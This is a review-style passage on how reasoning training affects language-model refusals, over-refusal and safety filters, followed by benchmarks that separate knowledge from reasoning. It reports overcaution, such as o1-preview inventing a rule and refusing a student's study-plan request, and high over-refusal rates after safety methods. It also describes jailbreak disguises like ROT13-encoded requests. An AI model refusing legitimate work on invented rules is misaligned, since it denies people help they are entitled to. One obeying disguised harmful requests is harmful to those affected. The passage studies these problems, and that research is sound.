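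Training on short, fixed thinking could also teach a model to think briefly about everything or to refuse harmless problems. Either would lower its mathematics score without erasing any ability. An over-refusal rate would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

The safety scores also depend on the test. After training on R1-ACT, the model was safe in an average of 98.4% of cases across three tests, but harmful in 40% of cases on the fourth.

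### Whether reasoning training erases refusals or hides them

Xie and colleagues report that as few as ten examples restored effective refusals. Knowledge of which requests are harmful probably survived the reasoning training, since learning it from scratch would presumably take more examples.

To test this directly, Li and colleagues first changed only the prompt, for example by adding demonstrations of refusals. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the demonstrations cut harmful responses from 33% to 17% on JailbreakBench and from 29% to 1% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The weights were the same, so the model could already refuse. But its GSM8K score also fell, from 88% to 77%.

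Li and colleagues then scored each weight in the network by its size multiplied by the strength of the signals that reach it, once for reasoning problems and once for a dataset of safe responses. They removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safe responses. This clearly reduced harmful responses, whereas removing 20% of the network at random made little difference. They conclude that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

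The second experiment is less convincing than the first. The method keeps the parts most used for safe responses, so the remaining network should tend to refuse. A model without its reasoning weights may also be too impaired to write a harmful answer that works. The researchers also chose the 40% and 30% cut-offs using results from JailbreakBench, one of the two tests they then used to show the effect.

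The idea is harder to apply to DeepSeek's distilled models, which did not start from safety-trained models and so had no deliberate safety training to mask. They may have learned to refuse from pretraining text, as Qwen3-14B-Base seems to have done, or from the distillation data. OpenThinker-7B is a better example because it started from a model that refused.

Whatever the explanation, a remedy based on it works well. The method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. For harmful requests, it pulls the model's hidden states towards those of the copy with its reasoning weights removed. For reasoning problems, it holds them close to those of the original model. At step t of T, the quantity it minimises is

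α(1 − t/2T) × (distance from the pruned copy on harmful requests) + α(t/2T) × (distance from the original model on reasoning problems)

where α is a constant. Training begins with all the weight on refusing and ends with the two aims weighted equally. It takes 300 steps and needs no written examples of safe responses. The researchers compared it with SafeChain, a dataset of about 50,000 harmful requests with safe, reasoned responses, to which they added ordinary reasoning examples to protect the model's abilities.

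| Model | Harmful on JailbreakBench: original | SafeChain | SafeReAct | MATH500: original | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33% | 27% | 0% | 81% | 66% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45% | 8% | 1% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23% | 7% | 0% | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 9% | 0% | 78% | 69% | 76% |

SafeChain lowered these models' MATH500 scores by 9 to 15 points, even with the added reasoning examples, while SafeReAct lowered them by only 1 or 2. SafeReAct raised refusals of harmless prompts by at most 2 points, from a starting rate of 2–3%, so the models weren't simply refusing everything. The harmful requests used in training came from HarmBench, which is much like the test collections, so the near-zero rates may not hold for requests disguised to get past a refusal.

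## Whether thinking before an answer improves safety decisions

Reasoning training can weaken a model's refusals, but it could also help the model decide what to refuse by teaching it to think before answering. Many requests look more or less harmful than they are. A model that first works out what the user wants and compares it with its safety rules should answer fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. Thinking helps models recall stored facts, so it might also help them recall and apply safety rules.

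### Teaching a model to consult its rules

OpenAI used this idea to train its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes the mistakes of earlier models to two causes. They had to answer instantly, and they had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples because their training never included the text of the rules. The new method has four steps:

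1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give the model requests together with the relevant safety rules. It writes reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer, and a reward model with access to the rules filters the results.
3. They remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on these examples by SFT. It now has to produce the rules from memory, so it learns both their content and how to apply them.
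4. They continue with RL, using the same reward model to score the answers.

One published example shows why thinking might be necessary. A user encoded a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, found that the user wanted to take payments the police couldn't trace, checked this against its rules and refused.

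The o1 system card from OpenAI (2024) compares the model with the non-thinking GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set, safe responses | 99% | 100% |
| Standard set, harmless requests answered | 91% | 93% |
| Harder set, safe responses | 71.3% | 92% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Text with images, safe responses | 99% | 96% |
| Text with images, harmless requests answered | 48% | 96% |

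On text requests, o1 was better at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On requests with images, it gave slightly fewer safe responses but answered twice as many harmless requests. We can't tell from these figures how much the thinking contributed, because o1 also had new safety training. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the method, adds that the disguised requests in the tests were essentially designed to fool models that don't reason about their rules, so new disguises might work better.

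Thinking can also produce needless refusals. OpenAI searched about 102,000 reasoning traces from o1-preview for signs of deception and found 91 in which the model had invented a rule and withheld information because of it. In one published case, a user asked for a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that institutions warn against using AI to cheat, concluded that it was not allowed to help, and refused.

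### Later results from the laboratories

GPT-5 still reasons about rules, but OpenAI changed what its training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The reasoning model o3 answered in full when the wording was technical, but refused when different wording made the same information sound more dangerous. Its reasoning had focused on the user's apparent intent.

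The newer training scores the answer itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The new reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe general explanation 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. In a comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, the new reward made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same on plainly harmless or malicious requests, and safe answers became more helpful. Both models reasoned before answering, so the improvement came from the training objective.

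*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests and that extended thinking raised the rate. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had refused 0.13%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A model can therefore do well on both measures, but this doesn't show whether thinking is the reason. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

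### Better decisions or just more refusals

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. With thinking off, it complies with 40 of the harmful ones and refuses 10 of the harmless ones. Turning thinking on halves the attack success rate to 20%, but the over-refusal rate could rise, fall or stay at 10%.

| Invented results | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
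| Thinking off | 40% | 10% |
| Thinking on, better decisions | 20% | 5% |
| Thinking on, selective extra refusals | 20% | 25% |
| Thinking on, random extra refusals | 20% | 55% |

Random refusals need no thinking at all. If the original model tossed a coin whenever it was about to comply, and refused on heads, it would comply with 20 harmful requests instead of 40. It would also refuse 45 of the 90 harmless requests it used to answer, for a total of 55. In general, random refusals that lower the attack success rate to a given level produce an over-refusal rate of

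old over-refusal rate + (1 − old over-refusal rate) × (1 − new attack success rate / old attack success rate)

An over-refusal rate of 25% is much better than that, but the model may only have become stricter. If it already ranked requests by how dangerous they seemed, it could start refusing lower-ranked ones without getting better at judging any of them. To find out, researchers could make the thinking-off model stricter, for instance through its system prompt, until its attack success rate is also 20%. If it then refuses more than 25% of harmless requests, thinking has improved the decisions.

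In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested nine methods for making reasoning models safer, using four open-weight models. None of the methods lowered both error rates on any model. The table shows three of the results, with the last column calculated from the formula above.

| Model and method | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate if extra refusals were random |
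|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 67% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 80% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeRemind | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 57% |

ThinkSafe trains a model on safe responses it wrote itself, and RAPO uses RL to reward safety reasoning that suits the risk of the request. SafeRemind involves no training and inserts into the model's thinking a question about whether the request might be harmful. Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly push models towards refusing. This fits SafeRemind, which did worse on Phi-4-Reasoning than refusing at random would have. It is less accurate for ThinkSafe and RAPO, which made models refuse far more selectively than chance, although they may only have made the models stricter.

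### Predicting a refusal before the thinking starts

Ri and colleagues also tested whether thinking helps the same four models without any added safety method. The fourth model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised to avoid refusal, and 2,885 harmless prompts that look harmful or touch on sensitive subjects. They chose difficult prompts because some of the models already refused nearly everything in the usual test sets. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

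They first trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the hidden state at the first token of the thinking to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. For this test they added more harmless prompts, bringing the total to 6,750. When one response ended in a refusal and another in compliance, the probe ranked the refusal higher in 84–95% of pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76–88%. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

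As a control, the researchers trained a classifier on the text of the first thinking token, and it did little better than guessing. This is a weak control, because a model often starts its thinking with the same word whatever the request. A classifier trained on the prompt's text would be a stronger one. It might do well just by recognising which collection a prompt came from, since GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one collection and 3% of those from another.

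Next, they sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, then

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

The measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the thinking, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A score of 0.2 means the less common outcome appeared about 5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that later thinking rarely changes the decision. However, the measure only compares answers that start from the same cut, so it would also be low for a model that always refused after 20% of its thinking and always complied after all of it.

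Turning thinking off is a more direct test. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and labelled each prompt by the majority outcome. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception when the researchers also counted changes too small to alter the majority. Forcing the models to think past the point where they would normally stop made little further difference.

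### Idle thinking or easy prompts

A probe can predict that a model will refuse a request even when the refusal depends on the model's thinking. Suppose a model decodes every ROT13 request while it thinks, and always refuses the harmful ones. A probe could learn that ROT13 requests tend to end in refusals and predict those refusals correctly, even though the model would have complied without thinking. Testing whether the thinking caused the refusals requires removing or changing it.

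When Ri and colleagues removed the thinking before an answer, the label changed for up to 30% of prompts. The thinking mostly raised or lowered a model's overall tendency to comply.

They also looked for points where thinking changes a decision. In 500 prompts with four traces each, they marked every point where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They then sampled 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. Only 15–34% of traces contained a switch, and 71–92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. But the switches that did have a significant effect moved the answer in the direction of the text 87–98% of the time. Real deliberation about safety therefore seems rare in these models, but it does occur.

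Some of the predictability probably comes from easy prompts. Ri and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary reasoning questions in which a probe could often predict the final answer from the first tokens when the question was easy, but did much worse when it was hard. Models get many of Ri and colleagues' own prompts wrong, but the decision may still be easy for a model, because a successful disguise makes the request look innocent and leaves nothing to deliberate about.

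The 32 answers per prompt could help to settle this by identifying the hard prompts, which are those the model refuses about half the time with thinking off. If thinking led to the right decision more often on these prompts, it would be useful even though it rarely changes decisions on the rest. If it instead made refusal more common, or less common, on both the harmful and the harmless ones, easy prompts would not explain the result.

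### Eighteen models in five families

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. It tests 18 models, ten of which form five pairs. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look sensitive. The study scores models by what it calls safety calibration:

safety calibration = share of harmful requests refused − over-refusal rate

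A perfect model scores 1, and a model that treats both kinds of request alike scores 0. Random refusals lower the score, and in the invented example above would reduce it from 0.50 to 0.25.

| Reasoning model | Non-reasoning model | Score with reasoning | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 |
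| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Only R1 clearly beat its non-reasoning counterpart. The differences for QwQ and Gemini were too small for the study to detect reliably. o4-mini had one of the highest refusal rates on harmful requests, at 96%, compared with 90% for GPT-4.1 Mini. But it also refused 49% of the harmless requests, while GPT-4.1 Mini refused about 7%.

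Most of the pairs differ in much more than whether the model thinks before answering. The two versions of Qwen3-235B are the most closely matched, since they share a base model. The non-thinking version was better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But if Alibaba trained the two versions separately from that base, some of the difference may come from training rather than thinking.

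The study attributes R1's advantage to its training objective. In the last stage of R1's RL, DeepSeek used a harmlessness reward that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. To test this explanation, the researchers also evaluated one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which was trained without RL.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 8% |
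| Distilled model (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 23% |

R1 made fewer of both kinds of error than V3, so it wasn't just stricter or more lenient. The distilled model learned to reason like R1 but missed many more harmful requests. This fits the explanation, but the distilled model is also much smaller and did not start from a safety-trained model. The study notes that o4-mini and Qwen3-235B Thinking probably had RL as well, so any benefit must depend on what the RL rewards.

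The amount of deliberation doesn't explain the differences. A classifier labeled 85% of Qwen3-235B Thinking's traces as weighing reasons for and against complying, compared with 68% of R1's, yet Qwen3 had the lowest score. Across the reasoning models, traces that weighed both sides led to the right decision 81% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests. Traces that treated the decision as straightforward led to the right decision on 97% of harmless requests but only 61% of harmful ones. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* treats this second kind of trace as a warning sign. These traces may be a result of the mistake instead of its cause, since a model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one has no reason to consider refusing.

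The researchers also told seven reasoning models to answer directly, without reasoning. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so. The score of o4-mini fell from 0.45 to 0.22, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The scores of R1, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini fell by about as much as o4-mini's or more, even though these models continued to reason. The instruction itself evidently made models less safe, so o4-mini's drop may have little to do with the lack of reasoning.

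### Catching harmful text when false alarms must be rare

Companies also use language models as filters that judge other text, for example to block unsafe requests. A filter scores each text, so its operators can choose how strict to make it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) used these scores to compare filters with thinking on and off at the same rate of false alarms. They tested filters for unsafe text and filters for answers unsupported by a source document. With thinking on, the filters were more accurate on average in both tasks, but they usually caught fewer cases when false alarms had to be rare.

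With thinking on, one safety filter, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When Chegini and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, the filter caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with thinking on and 40.0% with thinking off.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. At its ordinary setting, the filter with thinking would catch about 7,700 harmful requests and block about 151,000 harmless ones. If false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless requests, it would block at most 9,900 of them but catch only 1,380 harmful requests. The filter without thinking would catch 4,000 under the same limit.

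The cause seems to be overconfidence. With thinking on, most scores were close to 0 or 1, even for texts the filter misjudged. In one example, a filter gave a safe text a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. A stricter threshold can't remove an error like that without also removing many correct detections. With thinking off, wrong judgements tended to have middling scores, so a threshold could separate them from the right ones.

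The same pattern appeared in released reasoning models when the researchers blocked their thinking, so it doesn't depend on training a model specifically as a filter. Combining the scores produced with and without thinking kept most of the accuracy gained by thinking and still caught more cases at low false-alarm rates than thinking alone.

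## Test designs that separate reasoning from knowledge

Most science questions require both recall and reasoning, so an ordinary benchmark can't show which has improved. Researchers have therefore designed tests that hold one part constant, such as the facts or the solution steps, and vary another.

### Supplying the facts

If two models have the same facts in front of them, a difference in their scores can't come from one of them failing to recall those facts. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test called KRUX. One model answers a question with written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then lists the general facts in that reasoning, leaving out anything specific to the question. The model under test receives the list, followed by the question. For the polonium question, the list might include "Polonium-210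 has a half-life of about 138 days."

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after SFT on R1's solutions to about 462,000 mathematics problems. The table shows scores on GPQA.

| Model | No added facts | Facts from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen after mathematics SFT | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama after mathematics SFT | 36.2% | 53.8% |

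Giving the original models R1's facts raised their scores by 12 and 15 points, whereas mathematics training raised them by 4 and 8. According to the paper, the original models with R1's facts beat reasoning-trained models without them by at least 10%. That figure is relative, and the absolute lead over the best reasoning-trained model was about 4 to 6 points.

When both versions had R1's facts, the mathematics-trained models still led by 6 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. If the training had only improved recall, supplying the facts should have narrowed the gap, so the trained models had apparently also learned to use facts better. But they had learned from R1's solutions, which may have made R1's facts easier for them to use. On LabBench, a set of biology questions, the trained Qwen model had no lead once both versions had the facts.

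Li and colleagues then changed the source of the facts and kept the model the same. On MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen model scored 59.0% with facts from its own reasoning and 63.7% with facts from the mathematics-trained model's reasoning. To check whether the training had added those facts, the researchers turned them into quiz questions. The original model answered 82.5% correctly and the trained model 81.5%. The training therefore had not added these facts, but the trained model recalled more useful ones while working on a problem.

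This is the most direct evidence so far that mathematics training can improve recall without adding knowledge. But the facts that helped may have been among the 17.5% that the original model got wrong. Supplying only the facts that the model had answered correctly would rule this out.

A list of facts can also reveal a plan for solving the problem. A solver who reads the half-life of polonium-210, followed by the rule that heat equals the decay rate times the energy per decay, already knows most of the method. The researchers checked the lists from 300 reasoning traces by hand and found no leaked answers. They also gave the original models their own facts back, which changed their GPQA scores by only about a point, so the extraction step adds little. This control can't rule out that R1's lists contain R1's plans, because a model's own list contains only a plan it already had.

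The same team tried to isolate reasoning by selecting questions. They combined ten public science benchmarks into a suite called SciReas, then kept the 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini missed with little thinking and answered correctly with a lot. The gap between GPT-5's high and low thinking settings was 3.0 points on the full suite and 12.2 on this subset. In a sample checked by people, 90% of the wrong answers seemed to result from too little reasoning rather than missing knowledge. However, thinking also helps models recall facts, so some of these questions may be hard mainly because they require a fact that models can't recall immediately. Others probably got in by chance, since one wrong answer and one right answer were enough.

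### Replacing the facts

The opposite approach is to make stored facts useless. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) turns 161,000 linked facts from the public database Wikidata into two versions of an encyclopaedia with more than 6,000 pages. One version uses real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, and all dates move by 39 years. Common nouns stay the same, so a model can still use general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors.

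The two versions have nearly the same sentences and exactly the same links between pages. A language model wrote the invented version first, so that it couldn't add memorized facts about the real people and places. The researchers also removed any page whose real subject the model could still guess.

One question asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. Its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan, who doesn't exist. Both require finding the birthplace and then the person it was named after. The advantage of memory is

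knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

The table shows GPT-5-mini's results on 1,200 such pairs, scored by word overlap with the right answer.

| What the model could read | Real names | Invented names | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Pages from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Pages from repeated searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
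| All the pages needed, plus some irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The advantage disappeared when the model had all the pages it needed. The other three models in this test also scored 5 to 10 points higher with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts interfere with a model's use of the text in front of it. An ordinary reading test with real names can therefore understate how well a model reasons from a text.

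The model's memory explains only part of the advantage in the two search conditions. After one search, the top five results contained 56% of the needed pages when the names were real but only 45% when they were invented. The search system also uses language models, and it seems to work less well on unfamiliar names.

In a second task, a model has to get from one page to another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Showing it the text of each page cut the difference from 31 points to 22. In one case, a model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, though no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

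This task also allows a rough comparison between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart. With links only, the knowledge advantage was 27.9 points for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 27.4 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. The thinking version relied on memory about as much and was slightly worse at the task in both worlds. But every model had instructions to write out its thinking, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

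Subtracting the invented-world score from the real-world score measures how many points the model would lose without its stored facts. It doesn't separate memory from reasoning, because some of those points depend on both. With nothing to read, GPT-5-mini scored almost zero in the invented world, so nearly all of its 21.6 points in the real world count as knowledge advantage. But the model also had to combine two to four facts to get those answers right.

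### Matching the structure

A third design keeps the steps of the solution the same and changes the science. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, assembled 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a partner for each original problem, and three language models judged whether the pair matched. Here is one of the pairs:

- **Physics:** 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 K occupy 49.2 litres. What is the pressure?
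- **Chemistry:** A weak acid has a concentration C of 0.10 M and a dissociation constant Ka of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. What is the pH?

The physics problem needs the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, with the constant R = 0.0821. The pressure is 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2, or 1.0 atmosphere. The chemistry problem needs pH = −log √(Ka × C). Ka × C is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and its square root is 0.00134, so the pH is 2.87. In both cases the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the values and calculates.

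A model that can solve only one problem in such a pair presumably lacks the formula for the other, since the procedure is the same. Abdaljalil and colleagues used this logic to compare five reasoning configurations with standard ones, counting a gain whenever the reasoning configuration solved a problem that the standard one missed. A gain on both problems in a pair would suggest better reasoning, while a gain on only one would suggest better use of knowledge from that science. Of the 69 cases with any gain, 63 (91.3%) involved only one problem. They conclude that thinking on such problems mostly works as extended retrieval.

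The 91.3% doesn't support this conclusion, because gains scattered at random would give an even higher figure. There were 75 individual gains in 1,440 opportunities, a rate of 5.2%. If they fell independently, about 71 cases would have a gain on only one of the two problems and 2 would have gains on both, so 97% would look "knowledge-dependent". There were actually 6 double gains, which is slight evidence of shared reasoning, although four came from a single pair of models. A double gain is also impossible if the standard model has already solved one of the two problems.

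Many of the gains were probably due to chance. Turning thinking on corrected 21 of Qwen3-32B's answers and made 20 correct ones wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it corrected 8 and made 9 wrong. Both settings used a prompt to think step by step, so the models could write out a full solution even with thinking off. About 23% of all responses in the study were unusable, mostly because they reached the length limit.

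The paired problems aren't exactly matched either. The acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division. Another published pair is about flow through a channel that changes in size. The physics version gives diameters, which the solver has to square, while the chemistry version gives areas, so the solver can skip that step. In a pair about sample averages, both problems need the same statistical theorem, so they don't require separate knowledge. The printed answer to the second problem is also wrong. It repeats the first problem's answer, 0.6247, but the correct value is about 0.878.

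Whether o3-mini outperforms GPT-4o-mini depends on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, o3-mini scored 56.1% and GPT-4o-mini scored 36.9%, but on IsoSci, o3-mini scored 36.8% and GPT-4o-mini scored 61.5%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that o3-mini is worse at retrieving knowledge efficiently. But it would be surprising if o3-mini lacked undergraduate formulas when it does so much better on graduate-level questions, so a problem with answer format seems at least as likely.

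Matched pairs would be more informative if models were also tested with the formulas supplied. If a model solves the gas problem but can't solve the acid problem until it is given the formula, it first failed because it lacked the formula.

### Subtracting fast answers from slow ones

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, separate the two abilities without writing any new questions. They ask a model each question twice. For the fast answer, it replies immediately. For the slow answer, it revises its first reply through written reasoning. Then they define

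knowledge = accuracy of fast answers

reasoning = accuracy of slow answers − accuracy of fast answers

The weights and the questions stay the same, so differences between models can't affect the result. Across 15 models tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, slow answers were on average more accurate by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. Accuracy did not differ in psychology and sociology, and slow answers were less accurate by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science.

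Yang and colleagues also divide the change in accuracy into wrong answers that thinking corrects and right answers that it spoils. The smallest Llama model scored 35.1% with and without thinking, but thinking corrected 17.9% of its answers and spoiled 17.3%. They conclude that small models overthink, but guessing accounts for much of this switching. Under the formula that Harmon and colleagues use for forgetting, a model with 35.1% accuracy on four-option questions would change about 14% of its answers in each direction by chance alone. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, chance would change only about 1% in each direction, whereas thinking corrected 7.2% and spoiled 5.9%.

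A more basic problem is that subtracting the accuracy of fast answers from that of slow ones doesn't isolate reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking raises accuracy even on factual questions that mostly need a single step, and that meaningless filler text gives much of the same benefit. The subtraction would count all of that gain as reasoning.

The WikiProfile results also suggest that thinking recovers stored facts. The difference between the thinking and fast scores therefore combines better derivations, recovered facts and the benefit of extra computation. The fast score also mixes recall with inference, because a model can do some inference internally before it writes its first token.

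Thinking may still help models recall facts even though history scores did not generally rise. MMLU lists the possible answers, which already makes recall easier, and most of these models wrote out reasoning only because the prompt told them to. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained to reason, gained 4.1 points in history and 10.5 in law, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size lost about 2 points in each. Subtracting the scores cannot show whether QwQ-32B's gains came from recall, reasoning about the options or both.

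### Looking inside the model

Yang and colleagues also report that knowledge resides mainly in a model's lower layers and reasoning in its higher ones. If so, researchers might be able to tell which ability a task uses from the model's internal activity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such patterns across 24 benchmarks. They first labelled 8 as mainly about knowledge and 16 as mainly about reasoning, based on what the questions ask for. They then tested whether a model processes the two groups differently, but didn't calculate how much of a task is retrieval and how much is reasoning.

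One measure was sparsity, the share of numbers in a hidden state that are close to zero. In the lower layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sparsity varied considerably between benchmarks, but it depended heavily on how each prompt ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to every prompt, the new ranking of benchmarks by sparsity had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one. Sparsity didn't differ significantly between the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks before or after this change.

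Another measure worked better. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from the model's hidden state just before it answered. If the classifier succeeds, the model has the answer available before it writes anything, which is expected when it only has to retrieve a fact. The table shows how much more accurate the classifier was, at its best, than always picking the most common option.

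| Benchmark | Label | Advantage for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA (biomedical questions) | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA (mathematics word problems) | Reasoning | 11 points |

For the Llama and OLMo models in the study, the classifier barely beat the baseline on the two reasoning benchmarks. The two groups of benchmarks had different prompt templates, but swapping the templates didn't remove the contrast. Difficulty might explain part of the contrast, because Qwen answers about 95% of the SciQ questions correctly, and a classifier can't find a right answer that the model doesn't have. Without SciQ, the gap between the groups is small for Qwen, with only 4 points between BioMixQA and LogiQA.

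The evidence is also correlational. Wang and colleagues didn't alter or disable any part of a model, so they can't tell whether the patterns they found produce the answers. Someone also has to label the benchmarks beforehand, and some, such as GPQA-Diamond, are hard to classify.

The study also found that, compared with ordinary prompts, prompts to work step by step raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks in 14 of 16 models but had no detectable effect on knowledge scores. This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking helps recall. However, most of the knowledge benchmarks list the answer options, as MMLU does, and prompting a model to think is different from training it to think.

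A further experiment casts doubt on multiple-choice tests in general. On MathQA and SciQ, the researchers replaced the right option with "none of the above", making that the right answer. Accuracy typically fell by 35 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by about 1 point. A model that had worked out the answer should have noticed that it was missing. Models may also be reluctant to choose "none of the above", but the size of the drop suggests that they often pick whichever option looks most plausible. If so, they can choose the right option without fully recalling or deriving the answer. KRUX, IsoSci and the fast-and-slow method all rely largely on multiple-choice questions.

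### Labelling questions and checking single facts

It takes less work to sort existing questions by what they seem to need. Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to label biomedical questions as mainly requiring reasoning or mainly requiring knowledge. According to a summary by Abdaljalil and colleagues, only 32.8% of the questions required multi-step reasoning, and models consistently did worse on those. A high average score on a medical benchmark may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model reasons through a case.

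The classifier's errors affect this share. If it labelled 85% of each kind correctly, for example, a measured share of 32.8% would correspond to a true share of about 25%. Li and colleagues raise the deeper objection that such a label ignores what the tested model knows. The polonium question looks like a reasoning question, but a model that has memorized that a gram of polonium-210 gives off about 140 watts can skip most of the derivation, so it needs less reasoning to answer than a model that has not.

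The alternative is to check whether the model knows the relevant fact. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) did this for four kinds of clinical judgement. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease is taking metformin, a diabetes drug. The model is given the statement that the treatment will control her blood sugar and protect her kidneys, and has to decide whether it follows from the description, contradicts it or does neither. In a separate test of its knowledge, the model judges whether her dose is unsafe because of the kidney disease.

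Six models, including o3 and R1, averaged 91.8% on the separate checks and 25% on the main tasks. On drug regimens like the one in the example, they averaged 4%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't reason with it.

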